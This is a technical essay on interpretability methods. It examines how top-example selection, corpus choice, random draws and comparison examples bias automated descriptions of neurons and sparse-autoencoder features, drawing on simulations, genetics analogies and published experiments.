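A concept that has a correlation of 0.20 with activation explains 4% of the variation, but it appears to explain about 15% when a researcher compares only the most strongly and most weakly activating examples. Within the top examples alone, the same concept seems hardly related to activation, because those examples vary too little in activation. Preacher (2015) notes that selecting extreme groups leaves the regression slope unbiased but usually inflates correlations, especially those near 0.5, and advises against applying the inflated figures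 to the wider population.

Comparing only the two extremes exaggerates a real correlation but, unlike selecting on a collider, does not create one where none exists. In de Haas's simulations, unrelated measures had an average correlation of zero in extreme groups, and the false alarm rate stayed at the intended 5%. This result applies to a concept chosen in advance, but an explainer chooses the concept after reading the examples.

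De Haas also warns that comparing extreme groups can hide nonlinear relationships. For example, dogs are common in the middle of the snow-and-dogs neuron's range, so a comparison of its highest and lowest activations could easily miss them.

The formula fits SAE features poorly. A feature active on one context in ten thousand has no lower tail, because almost all of its activations are exactly zero. The "bottom 5%" would be an arbitrary selection of zeros, and so would nearly all of the "top 5%". The derivation also assumes that the scatter is the same at every activation level, but it changes with activation.

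When activation is treated as on or off, the legal-text feature from the earlier example has a correlation with legal text of 0.28 in the corpus and 0.89 in a balanced sample of active and inactive contexts. The formula predicts 0.98 for the balanced sample. The slope is the same in both, as Preacher's rule requires, because legal text is 89 percentage points more common among active contexts than inactive ones. But whether a context is legal varies much more among active contexts, 90% of which are legal, than among inactive ones, fewer than 1% of which are. Active contexts make up a much larger share of the balanced sample, so it has more scatter than the formula allows for. Inflation is therefore a serious problem for SAE features, but researchers should calculate it from the actual counts instead of the formula for normal data.

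### An experiment with three sampling rules

De Haas recommends that researchers who want to detect curved relationships choose people spread evenly across the range. Paulo and colleagues tested a similar idea on more than 500 SAE features. They compared three ways of choosing the passages given to the explainer: taking the top examples, picking activating examples at random, and taking equal numbers from different parts of the activation range.

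Whichever rule they used, the 100 activating passages in the test included ten from each decile of the feature's activations. Each decile holds a tenth of all activating passages, so the sample represents weak and strong activations in their true proportions. A test on top examples alone would have hidden any failure at lower activations, much as a medical test can look more sensitive when doctors try it only on severely ill patients.

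Descriptions based on top examples had higher specificity than the others but lower recall. Their accuracy fell as activation weakened and was worst in the lowest deciles. Accuracy also fell for descriptions based on the other two rules, but by less.

The overall differences were modest. The table shows median scores for features from a 131,000-feature SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. *Embedding* is a third test, in which a small model ranks passages by their similarity to the description. Guessing would score 0.5 on each of the three tests.

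| Passages shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating examples | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from different strengths | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Broader sampling raised the median score by two to four percentage points on fuzzing and detection. Scores varied much more than that from feature to feature. With top examples, the middle half of the detection scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.82. Descriptions based on top examples scored best on the embedding test. Paulo and colleagues don't explain why, but a description of one definite subject may resemble the passages more closely than one meant to cover everything.

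Two features illustrate these averages. The first activates on words such as "buffer". Given only the top examples, the explainer described the feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given a sample from the whole range of activations, it also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the name of a television character. The broader description raised accuracy from 0.74 to 0.93 on detection and from 0.80 to 0.95 on fuzzing. The feature seems to respond partly to a string of letters, and the top examples happened to share a meaning as well.

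For the second feature, broader sampling made the description much worse. Given the top examples, the explainer described food and events involving food, often with leftovers, and this description scored 0.89 on both tests. Given random examples, it vaguely described words near prepositions, articles and expressions of possession or quantity. That description scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, only slightly better than guessing. Presumably the weaker examples were too varied for the explainer to identify what they had in common, although the food description predicted many of them correctly.

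The examples that are best for finding a pattern may not be best for deciding how far it extends. A researcher could have the explainer generate a concept from the top examples, then revise it against passages from the whole range of activations. That would have kept the food description and shown that "Buffy" was missing. Paulo and colleagues did not test this procedure.

### Whether weak activations matter

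A defender of top examples could still argue that weak activations are mostly noise or have little effect on what the network does. If so, a description that ignores them loses very little.

An SAE's encoder computes each activation from how closely the model's internal state matches a direction associated with the feature. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) argues that a small activation is therefore probably noise, meaning that the feature has not detected anything, and recommends ignoring activations below a minimum threshold.

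La Rosa and colleagues found support for this view in the lowest of their five activation ranges, where 93% of neurons in a trained network matched only vague combinations such as "black or blue or grey". The share fell to 37% in the second-lowest range, 1% in the third and zero in the top two. To test whether such labels were meaningful, the researchers ran the same analysis on untrained networks, which have learned no concepts, and found labels of this kind in every range.

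Those figures also show that the reply applies to only a small part of the range. Almost all neurons matched more specific concepts in the third and fourth ranges, even though these lie below the strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network whose activations can be negative. In that network, the vague labels were most common in the middle range, which contained the values near zero. Closeness to zero therefore seems a better sign of noise than distance from the maximum.

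Paulo and colleagues' experiment provides a similar test for SAE features. Descriptions based on random examples had an advantage in predicting weak activations, which they should not have had if those activations were pure noise. However, a broader description can gain accuracy on weak activations just by leading the scorer to answer "yes" more often. This would also cause more mistakes on non-activating passages, and descriptions from random examples did cause more. Their slightly higher overall accuracy still suggests that at least some of the advantage was real.

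Oikarinen and Weng examined the second part of the reply, that weak activations have little effect. They set each channel of ResNet-50 (a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image) to zero and measured how the network's accuracy and error changed on each image. They ranked the images by how strongly each activated the channel and added up the absolute changes. The table shows the share of the total effect that came from the images with the strongest activations.

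| Images included, strongest first | First layer | Last group of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 14% | 10% |
| 10% | 12% | 39% | 31% |
| 50% | 55% | 85% | 77% |

The 15 strongest images, which are all that one earlier explanation method used, accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the effect. Even the top tenth accounted for less than a third. Individually, an image among the top 100 had over seven times the average effect, and one in the weaker half had less than half the average. But there are so many weaker activations that together they account for most of what a channel does.

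In a related experiment, La Rosa and colleagues removed the activations in one range at a time. Removing the lowest range changed 9.7% of the network's predictions, and removing any one of the other four changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. Removing only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%, a large effect for so few activations.

Neither experiment shows that weak activations carry a concept. Removing noise from a network can also change its output, particularly if later layers have adapted to the usual level of noise. In ResNet18, for example, removing the lowest range of activations changed almost a tenth of the predictions, even though nearly all the labels for that range were meaningless. Oikarinen and Weng also tried replacing each neuron's activations with the values predicted from its description. On a scale where 1 is a perfect replacement and 0 is no better than always using the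 neuron's average, their descriptions scored 0.07 and earlier descriptions scored 0.02 or less. Nobody has yet described most of these neurons' effect, and some of it may have no simple description.

These causal experiments used image networks, in which many neurons are active on most inputs. An SAE feature, by contrast, has no effect where it is zero, so the useful comparison is between its strong and weak nonzero activations. Suppose a feature has 1,000 nonzero activations that follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones. The top 40 would then account for about 17% of the total activation. If the feature's effect were proportional to its activation, the other 83% of the effect would come from passages the explainer wasn't shown. The true share could be higher or lower, and researchers can measure it by removing a feature's activations one range at a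 time.

A minimum threshold is still reasonable if researchers set it where recognisable concepts begin to disappear. In La Rosa and colleagues' ResNet18 results, that point would be in the lowest or second-lowest of the five ranges, far below the top 0.5%. Researchers who prefer a higher threshold can include it in the description. For the football-and-chess feature, "chess, when the activation is above 8" is accurate, though "chess" alone is a poor description.

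## How the text collection and the random draw shape the pattern found

A feature's top examples are only the passages that activate it most strongly in one particular collection of text. If the collection in the football-and-chess example had contained no chess, the top 40 passages would all have been about football, with activations of about 2 instead of 10. An explainer would then have described the same feature differently.

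A corpus often combines text from several sources, such as forums, encyclopedias and novels, which differ in many ways. If a feature activates slightly more on one source, that source can supply most of the top examples. The explainer may then describe something typical of the source that has no effect on the feature.

### How small differences grow among the top examples

Suppose a corpus is half forum posts and half encyclopedia passages. A feature responds weakly to informal wording, so its average activation is slightly higher on forum posts. Within each source, activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what share of the strongest activations comes from forum posts.

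| Activations included | Averages differ by 0.5 | Averages differ by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% |
| Top 10% | 71% | 87% |
| Top 1% | 80% | 95% |
| Top 0.1% | 85% | 97% |
| Top 0.01% | 88% | 99% |

Suppose that 90% of forum posts contain a question mark, compared with 1% of encyclopedia passages, and that question marks have no relation to activation within either source. If the averages are 0.5 apart, question marks appear in about 46% of the whole corpus, 77% of the top 0.1% and 14% of the bottom 0.1%. Comparing the top examples with random inputs gives question marks an odds ratio of about 4, and comparing them with the bottom examples gives about 19, even though the odds ratio within either source is 1.

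An explainer who described this feature as "questions" would report a real association in the corpus. But adding a question mark to a passage would not change the activation, and the association would disappear in a corpus of only forum posts.

The effect doesn't require normally distributed activations. Suppose an SAE feature has 500 nonzero activations in each source, both sets follow exponential distributions, and the average is 20% higher for forum posts. About 26 of the top 40 examples would then be forum posts.

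### Population stratification in genetics

Geneticists call this problem *population stratification*. It arises when a study combines groups of different ancestry that differ both in the trait under study and in how common a genetic variant is. The variant can then appear to affect the trait even if it has no effect.

In *A Cautionary Note on the Effects of Population Stratification*, Panarella and Burkett (2019) examined how much worse confounding by ancestry becomes when researchers study only people at the two extremes of a trait. They simulated groups of 5,000 people from two hidden populations whose average trait values differed by a fifth of a standard deviation. Within each population, they assigned a genetic variant independently of the trait, so any association between the two came from ancestry. They then compared three samples of 1,000 people each: the top and bottom tenths, the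 top tenth plus an equal number chosen at random from the rest, and a fully random sample.

The tests should give a false positive 5% of the time. In one typical setting, where the variant's frequency was 50% in one population and 70% in the other, the false positive rate was 12% for random samples and 28% for samples from the two extremes. Comparing the top tenth with randomly chosen people gave nearly the same rate as a random sample.

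Panarella and Burkett also tried realistic figures for women's height and a lactose-tolerance variant. French women are on average about 3 cm taller than Italian women, and the variant's frequency is 43% in France and 29% in Italy. When half the people came from each country, the most error-prone test linked the variant to height in 25% of random samples and 58% of samples from the extremes of height.

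Larger samples made the problem worse. In a milder case, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 10,000 people raised the false alarm rate for the extremes from 7% to 14%. Ancestry creates a real difference between tall and short people in how common the variant is, and a larger sample makes any real difference easier to detect. By the same reasoning, reading more top examples from a mixed corpus will not remove a false pattern that comes from the mixture.

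Adjusting for ancestry removes the confounding. Panarella and Burkett estimated each person's ancestry from 5,000 other genetic variants and included the estimates in a logistic regression. In a severe case, this reduced the false alarm rate from 88% to 6%. They say their results should in theory apply to any confounding variable.

A feature's activation corresponds to height, a concept to the variant, and the source of the text to ancestry. Researchers often know the source of each passage, so they can compare passages from the same source. In the forum example, question marks appear in 90% of both the top forum posts and all forum posts, so the false association disappears.

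Adjustment is harder when the sources have no labels, as in text gathered from the open web. A researcher could group passages by topic or style, but this risks removing a real effect if the feature responds to the topic itself. Panarella and Burkett describe a similar difficulty for studies that record only a few selected genes, which are unsuitable for estimating ancestry because they may affect the trait.

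Combining groups can also hide where an effect occurs. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note, describes an SAE feature that seemed important for identifying the right name in a sentence. The average over the whole dataset supported this, but the feature was involved only when the names appeared in one particular order.

### One neuron with three apparent meanings

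The choice of corpus can completely change what a neuron appears to mean. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of a language model that Google released in 2018. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, randomly selected Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the activations of the 768 neurons in the final layer at a marker position that researchers commonly use to represent the whole sentence.

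Among the Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about what particular songs meant. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940 and a football club's talks about a new stadium. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Anyone who used only one of these corpora would have found a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

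To find out how common such patterns were, Bolukbasi and colleagues judged sets of ten sentences, with two annotators for each set. A set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (a combination of neurons with randomly chosen weights), or ten sentences picked at random. The annotators knew the corpus but not which kind of set they were judging. They counted any property that at least three sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length.

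| Type of set | Number of sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average number of sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.1 |

The patterns usually changed with the corpus. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four.

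Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for this. One is that the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's internal space, so distinct that a simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from. The strongest activations in each corpus therefore come from different kinds of sentence, and they also differ in strength. When the researchers compared a neuron's top ten sentences in one corpus with its top ten in another, the two ranges of activation overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other comparisons, every top sentence from one corpus activated the neuron less than every top sentence from the other.

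This explains why the patterns differ between corpora, but not why patterns appear at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues point to BERT's tendency to place similar sentences close together. If one question about song lyrics lies far out in some direction, other questions about lyrics probably do too, and together they fill the top ten. In support of this, the similarity among top sentences was nearer to that of close neighbours in sets with a pattern than in sets without one.

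Unusual sentences also appear in many top-ten lists. The 1% of Quora questions that lay farthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. Such a sentence reveals little about how any one of those neurons differs from the others. But the patterns persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1% or 10% of questions, so these outliers were not their main cause.

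The third reason is annotator error. Some annotators found patterns far more easily than others, and a few of those patterns were probably imaginary. Error can't be the whole explanation, though, because annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences.

Similar changes occur in image networks, even when a program assigns the labels. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 neurons in a scene classifier using two collections of annotated images. The two labels were very different for 60 of the neurons. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" using one collection and "horse" using the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences in the collections' content are responsible. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the images in one collection and 0.5% in the other.

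### What random directions show

In epidemiology, a *negative control* is a comparison in which investigators expect no effect. For example, if a flu vaccine seemed to prevent broken legs, the people who chose vaccination probably differed from the others in some way besides vaccination. The random directions in the BERT experiment are a similar check, because nobody expects a random combination of 768 neurons to represent one specific concept.

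Annotators found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons. A recognisable pattern is therefore only weak evidence that a neuron has a specific meaning that a random direction would lack, because the strength of that evidence depends on the ratio of the two rates, 0.80/0.82, which is close to 1. However, the samples were small, and the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction.

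The sets of random sentences control for the annotators' readiness to see patterns and for the tendency of each corpus to repeat certain topics. Annotators agreed on a pattern in only 14% of these sets, so most of the patterns in the top sentences were real similarities, though they were poor evidence about what the neuron represents.

BERT's neurons may still be meaningful, and some directions do seem to have a stable meaning, although people may not recognise it from the top ten sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for stable meanings by dividing each neuron's activations into fifths and counting how often common words appeared in each fifth. Within a single corpus, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall across the five groups, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% did so in all four corpora, but if the corpora varied independently, chance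 would produce fewer than one such pair in ten million.

### How much SAE scores depend on the corpus and the draw

Most features of an SAE are zero on most text, unlike BERT's neurons, which might make their top examples more consistent. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues measured how far the choice of examples affects SAE features in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied one part of the pipeline at a time:

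- the corpus, using the Pile (a mixed collection on which the SAEs were trained), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub;
- the draw, using five random selections of ten passages from each feature's top 100;
- the explainer, using two language models;
- the wording, using each original description and three paraphrases.

They scored the descriptions by simulation, detection, fuzzing and *purity*. Purity is high if the passages that clearly express the described concept also have the strongest activations.

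Van der Ben and colleagues summarised the results with the *intraclass correlation coefficient*, a measure of reliability:

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

A value of 1 means that each feature keeps the same score whatever the researchers change. A value near 0 means that one feature's scores vary as much as scores from different features. Estimates can fall slightly below 0 when scores show no consistency. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values under 0.5 as poor.

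| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia-160M | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Corpus | Apertus-8B | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw | Pythia-160M | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Draw | Apertus-8B | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |

All sixteen values are poor. Detection was more reliable when the explainer changed, at 0.75 and 0.85 in the two models, and more reliable still under paraphrasing, at 0.82 and 0.93. Fuzzing was unreliable even under paraphrasing, at 0.24 and 0.27.

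Many researchers use these scores to compare SAE architectures, so van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the architecture. Of the five sources they considered, architecture accounted for at most 3% of the variation in seven of the eight combinations of model and score, and 15% in the other, detection in Apertus-8B. For simulation in Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 50%, the corpus for 38% and architecture for 2%. These shares are approximate and depend on the alternatives tested. For example, including a corpus as unusual as computer code probably increased the corpus's share.

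#### Why the draw had such a large effect

One feature in Pythia-160M received almost the same description, about algebraic equations and variables, in all five draws. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise in the simulation score came from the passages used to test the description.

Some of the variation affected all features together. The average simulation scores in the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 for Pythia-160M, and the averages for Apertus-8B followed almost the same sequence. If the examples had been drawn independently for each feature, the differences between draws would have nearly averaged out over the 159 or more features in each experiment. Each numbered draw therefore probably had something in common across features and models, perhaps because the same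 random seed picked the same positions from every feature's top 100 examples.

The feature rankings were also unstable across draws. A shift that affects all features equally would not cause this, although it would lower the reliability coefficient. The ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict. When only the wording changed, the overlap was 28 times the chance level in Pythia-160M and 44 times in Apertus-8B.

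Detection has a different problem, because Van der Ben and colleagues tested each description on ten activating and ten non-activating passages. A single changed answer therefore moves the score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation of detection scores among features in each draw. Using 100 passages of each kind, as Paulo and colleagues did, would reduce the effect of one answer to 0.005 and might make the test considerably more reliable.

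The corpora were small, at 10,000 passages of 32 tokens each. Of 258 Pythia-160M features that activated somewhere in the Pile sample, only 143 activated on at least ten passages. For the rest, a list of "top examples" would have included every activating passage. Pipelines that use millions of tokens may give more stable results.

#### Noise or real specialisation

Low reliability across corpora is harder to interpret than low reliability across draws, because it can reflect a real property of the feature. For example, a feature that responds to something found only in prose should score differently on computer code.

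Van der Ben and colleagues reply that scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of text. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on one overlapped with the top ten on the other no more than chance would predict. This is suggestive, but the measure is very rough because chance predicts an overlap of only about half a feature. The Pile also contains academic papers and code, so specialisation could still explain some of the disagreement. Some disagreement between corpora is also inevitable, since two draws from the same corpus disagreed so much.

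One Apertus-8B feature seemed to represent titles and headings in the Pile, the ends of phrases in C4, passive constructions with "by" in Wikipedia and assembly-language code on GitHub. Like BERT's neuron 221, it had a plausible meaning in each corpus but no obvious common one. By contrast, a Pythia-160M feature represented bacteria and disease in three corpora and computer viruses in the GitHub code. Together, these descriptions suggest a broader concept of infection that no single corpus revealed.

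Van der Ben and colleagues report that descriptions remained similar in every condition, even when scores did not. They measured the cosine similarity between numerical representations of two descriptions, which has a maximum of 1. For Apertus-8B, it averaged 0.82 across corpora and 0.88 across draws. But the feature with four unrelated descriptions had a similarity of 0.81, so an average of 0.82 is weak evidence of agreement. The descriptions seem fairly stable across draws but much less stable across corpora.

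### Comparing SAEs with random baselines

The BERT experiment used random directions to test whether patterns were specific to neurons. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, and compared them with three partly random versions.

- With a *frozen decoder*, the directions that rebuild the model's internal state keep their random starting values.
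- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, those directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- With a *frozen encoder*, the directions that determine which inputs activate each feature stay random. Training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

For 200 features from each SAE, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description based on up to 15 top examples. It then judged which of 100 further passages activated the feature, as half of them did. For one widely used SAE design, average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.88 for the soft-frozen version.

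The best random versions also scored close to the trained ones on two tests that don't use written descriptions. The first measures how well a single feature indicates a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, and the random version scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 for the trained one. In the second, researchers change features to edit one fact in the model's answer without changing others, and the random version scored 0.73 compared with 0.72 for the trained one.

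The soft-frozen version is far from random, which makes the near-tie in descriptions less surprising. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, to a learned direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional internal state typically have a similarity of only about 1/√2,304, or 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore still learn a lot, and its encoder trains without restriction.

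The frozen encoder is a closer match to the random directions in BERT. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so training clearly helps. Still, a frozen-encoder SAE with tens of thousands of features would have thousands of random features that an explainer could describe fairly well. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

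In a test on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four still accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data. They mostly found the most common features. Accurate descriptions of an SAE's features would not reveal how many others it had missed.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They gave Pythia models random weights, trained SAEs on them in the usual way and scored 100 features from each SAE by fuzzing. At the largest size, 6.9 billion parameters, the random and trained models had similar scores. The scores differed more in small models.

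In a further control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained model but replaced each input token's vector with random noise, so that the same word had a different vector every time it appeared. Scores fell almost to chance, so the scorer was not approving every description. A network with random weights still gives each word a consistent vector, and an SAE can turn this into features that activate on particular words. Features from the random models did tend to activate on one or a few tokens, while features from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

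### What each check can detect

Repeated draws from one corpus expose patterns that arose by chance. Suppose an explainer reads ten passages and could notice any of 50 unrelated traits, each present in a fifth of the feature's activating passages. Any one trait has only a 3% chance of appearing in five or more of the ten passages, but the chance that at least one trait does so is 81%. In a second draw, the trait that stood out has only a 3% chance of appearing that often again. But repeated draws cannot reveal a confounded corpus. Every set of top examples from the mixture of forum posts and encyclopedia passages would tend to contain too many question marks.

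Using several corpora can reveal that error, as long as the confounded traits do not occur together in all of them. Researchers need several draws from each corpus to estimate how much the descriptions differ by chance. If descriptions differ more between corpora than between draws, comparisons within each corpus can help distinguish confounding from specialisation. The example feature would activate no more on encyclopedia passages with question marks than on those without. A feature that really responded to questions would activate more on questions in both sources, even if questions were rare in one of them.

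Random baselines show whether a good score requires a learned feature. When 30% of features with random encoders score above 0.7, a score of 0.75 is weak evidence that training gave a feature its meaning. The explanation may still be accurate. If a random direction reliably activates on dates, "dates" correctly describes when it activates, even though the network never learned to use that direction.

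## How the choice of comparison examples changes the concept inferred

Changing the comparison examples, or *foils*, can lead a researcher to describe a feature differently even when its top examples stay the same. A useful description picks out something that the top examples have and the foils lack. For instance, if every top example were in English, an explainer would be unlikely to mention this unless some of the foils were in other languages.

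### One feature and four descriptions

Suppose a feature activates only on the English word "bank" in its financial sense. It is active on 500 of the 1,000,000 contexts in a corpus. Of the million, 900,000 are in English and 30,000 are about finance. Another 50 are about riverbanks. The financial contexts include 20 in German that mention a *Bank*, which has the same spelling and financial meaning.

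An explainer could compare the top examples with any of four sets of foils:

- Random text differs from the top examples most obviously in topic, so the explainer suggests "finance".
- English text about loans and shares that never mentions a bank has the same topic, so the explainer suggests "the word *bank*".
- Text about river banks contains the same word, so the explainer suggests "*bank* in its financial sense".
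- German text about banks has the same word and the same meaning, so the explainer suggests "English".

All four descriptions have a recall of 1, because each is true of every context that activates the feature. The table shows their precision in the corpus and their specificity on each set of foils. The last row gives the correct description.

| Description | Precision in the corpus | Random inactive text | Other financial text | River banks | German *Bank* |
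|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The word "bank" | 0.88 | over 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Bank" in its financial sense | 0.96 | over 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| English | 0.0006 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The English word "bank" in its financial sense | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Random text easily shows that "English" is a poor description, but it barely separates the other descriptions. Among 100 random foils, "finance" would be wrong about three times and "the word *bank*" almost certainly never. Foils that mention river banks rank those two in the wrong order. They give "finance" a perfect score and "the word *bank*" zero, although in the corpus "the word *bank*" is right 88% of the time and "finance" only 2%.

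The three specialised sets each test a different part of the correct description, and an explainer who saw a few foils of each kind could work out all of it. But the researcher has to suspect a mistake before choosing the foils that would reveal it, and few people would think of German.

Real descriptions can contain the same error. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a feature that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions, listed it as responding to third-person singular verbs. That description fit the examples, since "Hates" is such a verb, but passages containing other third-person singular verbs, such as "walks" or "sings", would have ruled it out.

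### Five kinds of comparison

Researchers can use no comparison examples, or choose them in one of four ways. The table uses the "bank" feature to illustrate each option, except where that feature is not a useful example.

| Comparison | What it can reveal | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| None | What the activating passages have in common | Whether inactive passages have it too |
| Random inputs | That finance is far more common when the feature is active | Mistakes about rare things, such as river banks |
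| Lowest-activating inputs | An opposite concept, if activations can be negative | Anything in the middle of the range |
| Hard negatives | That a close alternative, such as "the word *bank*", is too broad | How rarely that alternative goes wrong in ordinary text |
| Matched inputs | What matters among passages with the same topic or source | The topic or source itself |

### Explaining without foils

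Explainers often receive no comparison examples. The pipeline that Paulo and colleagues used provides none, and neither does Delphi, an EleutherAI software library that *automating interpretability with agents 2* describes as the current standard for labelling SAE features.

An explainer in this position still implicitly compares the examples with its general idea of what text is like, which is why it would not answer "English" for the "bank" feature. This comparison is no better than one with a real random sample at distinguishing "finance" from "*bank* in its financial sense".

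Some researchers also leave foils out of the check. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a two-step filter in which a language model judges existing descriptions against activating examples. The model first decides whether each example matches the description, then rates how consistently the examples fit, giving the top mark when nearly all the marked words "express the same clear local property". The model is instructed to be wary of vague descriptions and not to reward those that give only the topic of the sentence, so "finance" would probably do badly. But "the word *bank*" is neither vague nor a topic, and it fits all 500 activating contexts. This kind of check measures recall, and a description can have perfect recall while being far too broad.

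### The low end of the range

Comparing a feature's highest activations with its lowest may show what the feature distinguishes, depending on what the lowest activations are.

#### Opposites

Many neurons and directions can take negative values, and inputs at the negative end may have a meaning of their own. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) gives an example from a model that classifies the sentiment of sentences. For individual features, the researchers collected the words associated with high activations and those associated with strongly negative ones. When they replaced a word from the first group in a sentence with a random word from the second, the model's prediction changed 73.1% of the time (± 3 percentage points).

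An explainer who compared the two ends of such a feature might describe it as positive versus negative wording. That could be right, but the two ends need not be opposites. A feature could rise on praise and fall on computer code for unrelated reasons, and the explainer might then describe it as detecting ordinary prose, because praise is prose and code isn't. Comparing each end separately with random inputs would show that most prose is in the middle of the range.

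#### Ties at zero

An SAE feature usually has no negative activations, and most of its activations are exactly zero. For example, in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 in which at most 64 of the 3,072 features can be active on any token, so the average feature is zero on about 98% of tokens.

A program that selects the 50 lowest activations has to choose among the many examples tied at zero. If it chooses at random, the result is a random sample. If it takes the first 50 in the file, they may all come from one document or source, and the explainer may describe how that source differs from the rest of the corpus.

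The encoder in these SAEs first computes a value for every feature, then keeps only the 64 largest positive values and sets the rest to zero. A feature can therefore be zero on a passage that contains its concept because 64 other features had higher values. Researchers can rank a feature's inactive inputs by their values from before this step. The inputs with the highest values are near misses, which would make good hard negatives, and those with the most negative values may contain an opposite concept.

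#### Mild cases

An input with a low activation above zero is like a mild case of a disease, and a study that recruits people with mild disease as controls will underestimate the effect of the exposure.

The legal-text feature from the earlier example shows how large the error can be. Legal text makes up 90% of its active contexts and about 0.9% of its inactive ones, so the odds ratio is 979. If a fifth of the controls were actually weakly active contexts, and 90% of those were also legal text, then legal text would make up nearly 19% of the controls and the odds ratio would fall to about 39.

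Comparing strong and weak activations helps explain what makes a feature respond more strongly, rather than what makes it respond at all. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that separates these questions. The researchers invented 80 features whose correct explanations they knew. For each feature, they made 18 sets of three inputs, one each with high, middle and zero activation. They also wrote two explanations that both correctly identify the zero input as inactive and the other two as active, but one of them reverses the order of high and middle. A scorer therefore has a basis for preferring the correct explanation only when asked to predict how strongly the feature activates, not just whether it is active.

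Researchers who use weakly activating examples as contrasts can describe a feature too narrowly. If a "bank" feature also activated weakly on "banking", an explainer who saw "banking" among the contrasts would conclude that the feature does not activate on it.

### Hard negatives

Randomly chosen comparison examples are especially poor at testing descriptions of rare features. River banks appear in 50 of the million contexts in the example, so a researcher would have to read about 20,000 random contexts on average to find one. In 2024, EleutherAI called randomly sampled counterexamples a weak signal for precision and predicted that the problem would get worse as larger SAEs produced rarer and more specific features.

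EleutherAI used neighbouring features to find foils. SAE features with similar decoder directions often have related meanings, so the researcher looks for passages that activate a neighbour but not the feature itself. A feature for river banks or for loans might supply useful foils for the "bank" feature. EleutherAI warned that its version did not fully account for neighbouring features that tend to be active together. Passages that activate only one of such a pair may be unusual.

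Neighbours also provide a test for descriptive collision, where one explanation describes many features (McCann, 2026, *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*). Suppose an SAE has 30 features that respond to different aspects of finance, and an explainer labels all of them "finance". Each label would score well if the foils were random text. But if the foils for one feature came from passages that activate the other 29, the label would fit them as well as it fits the activating examples, and the scorer could only guess which were which.

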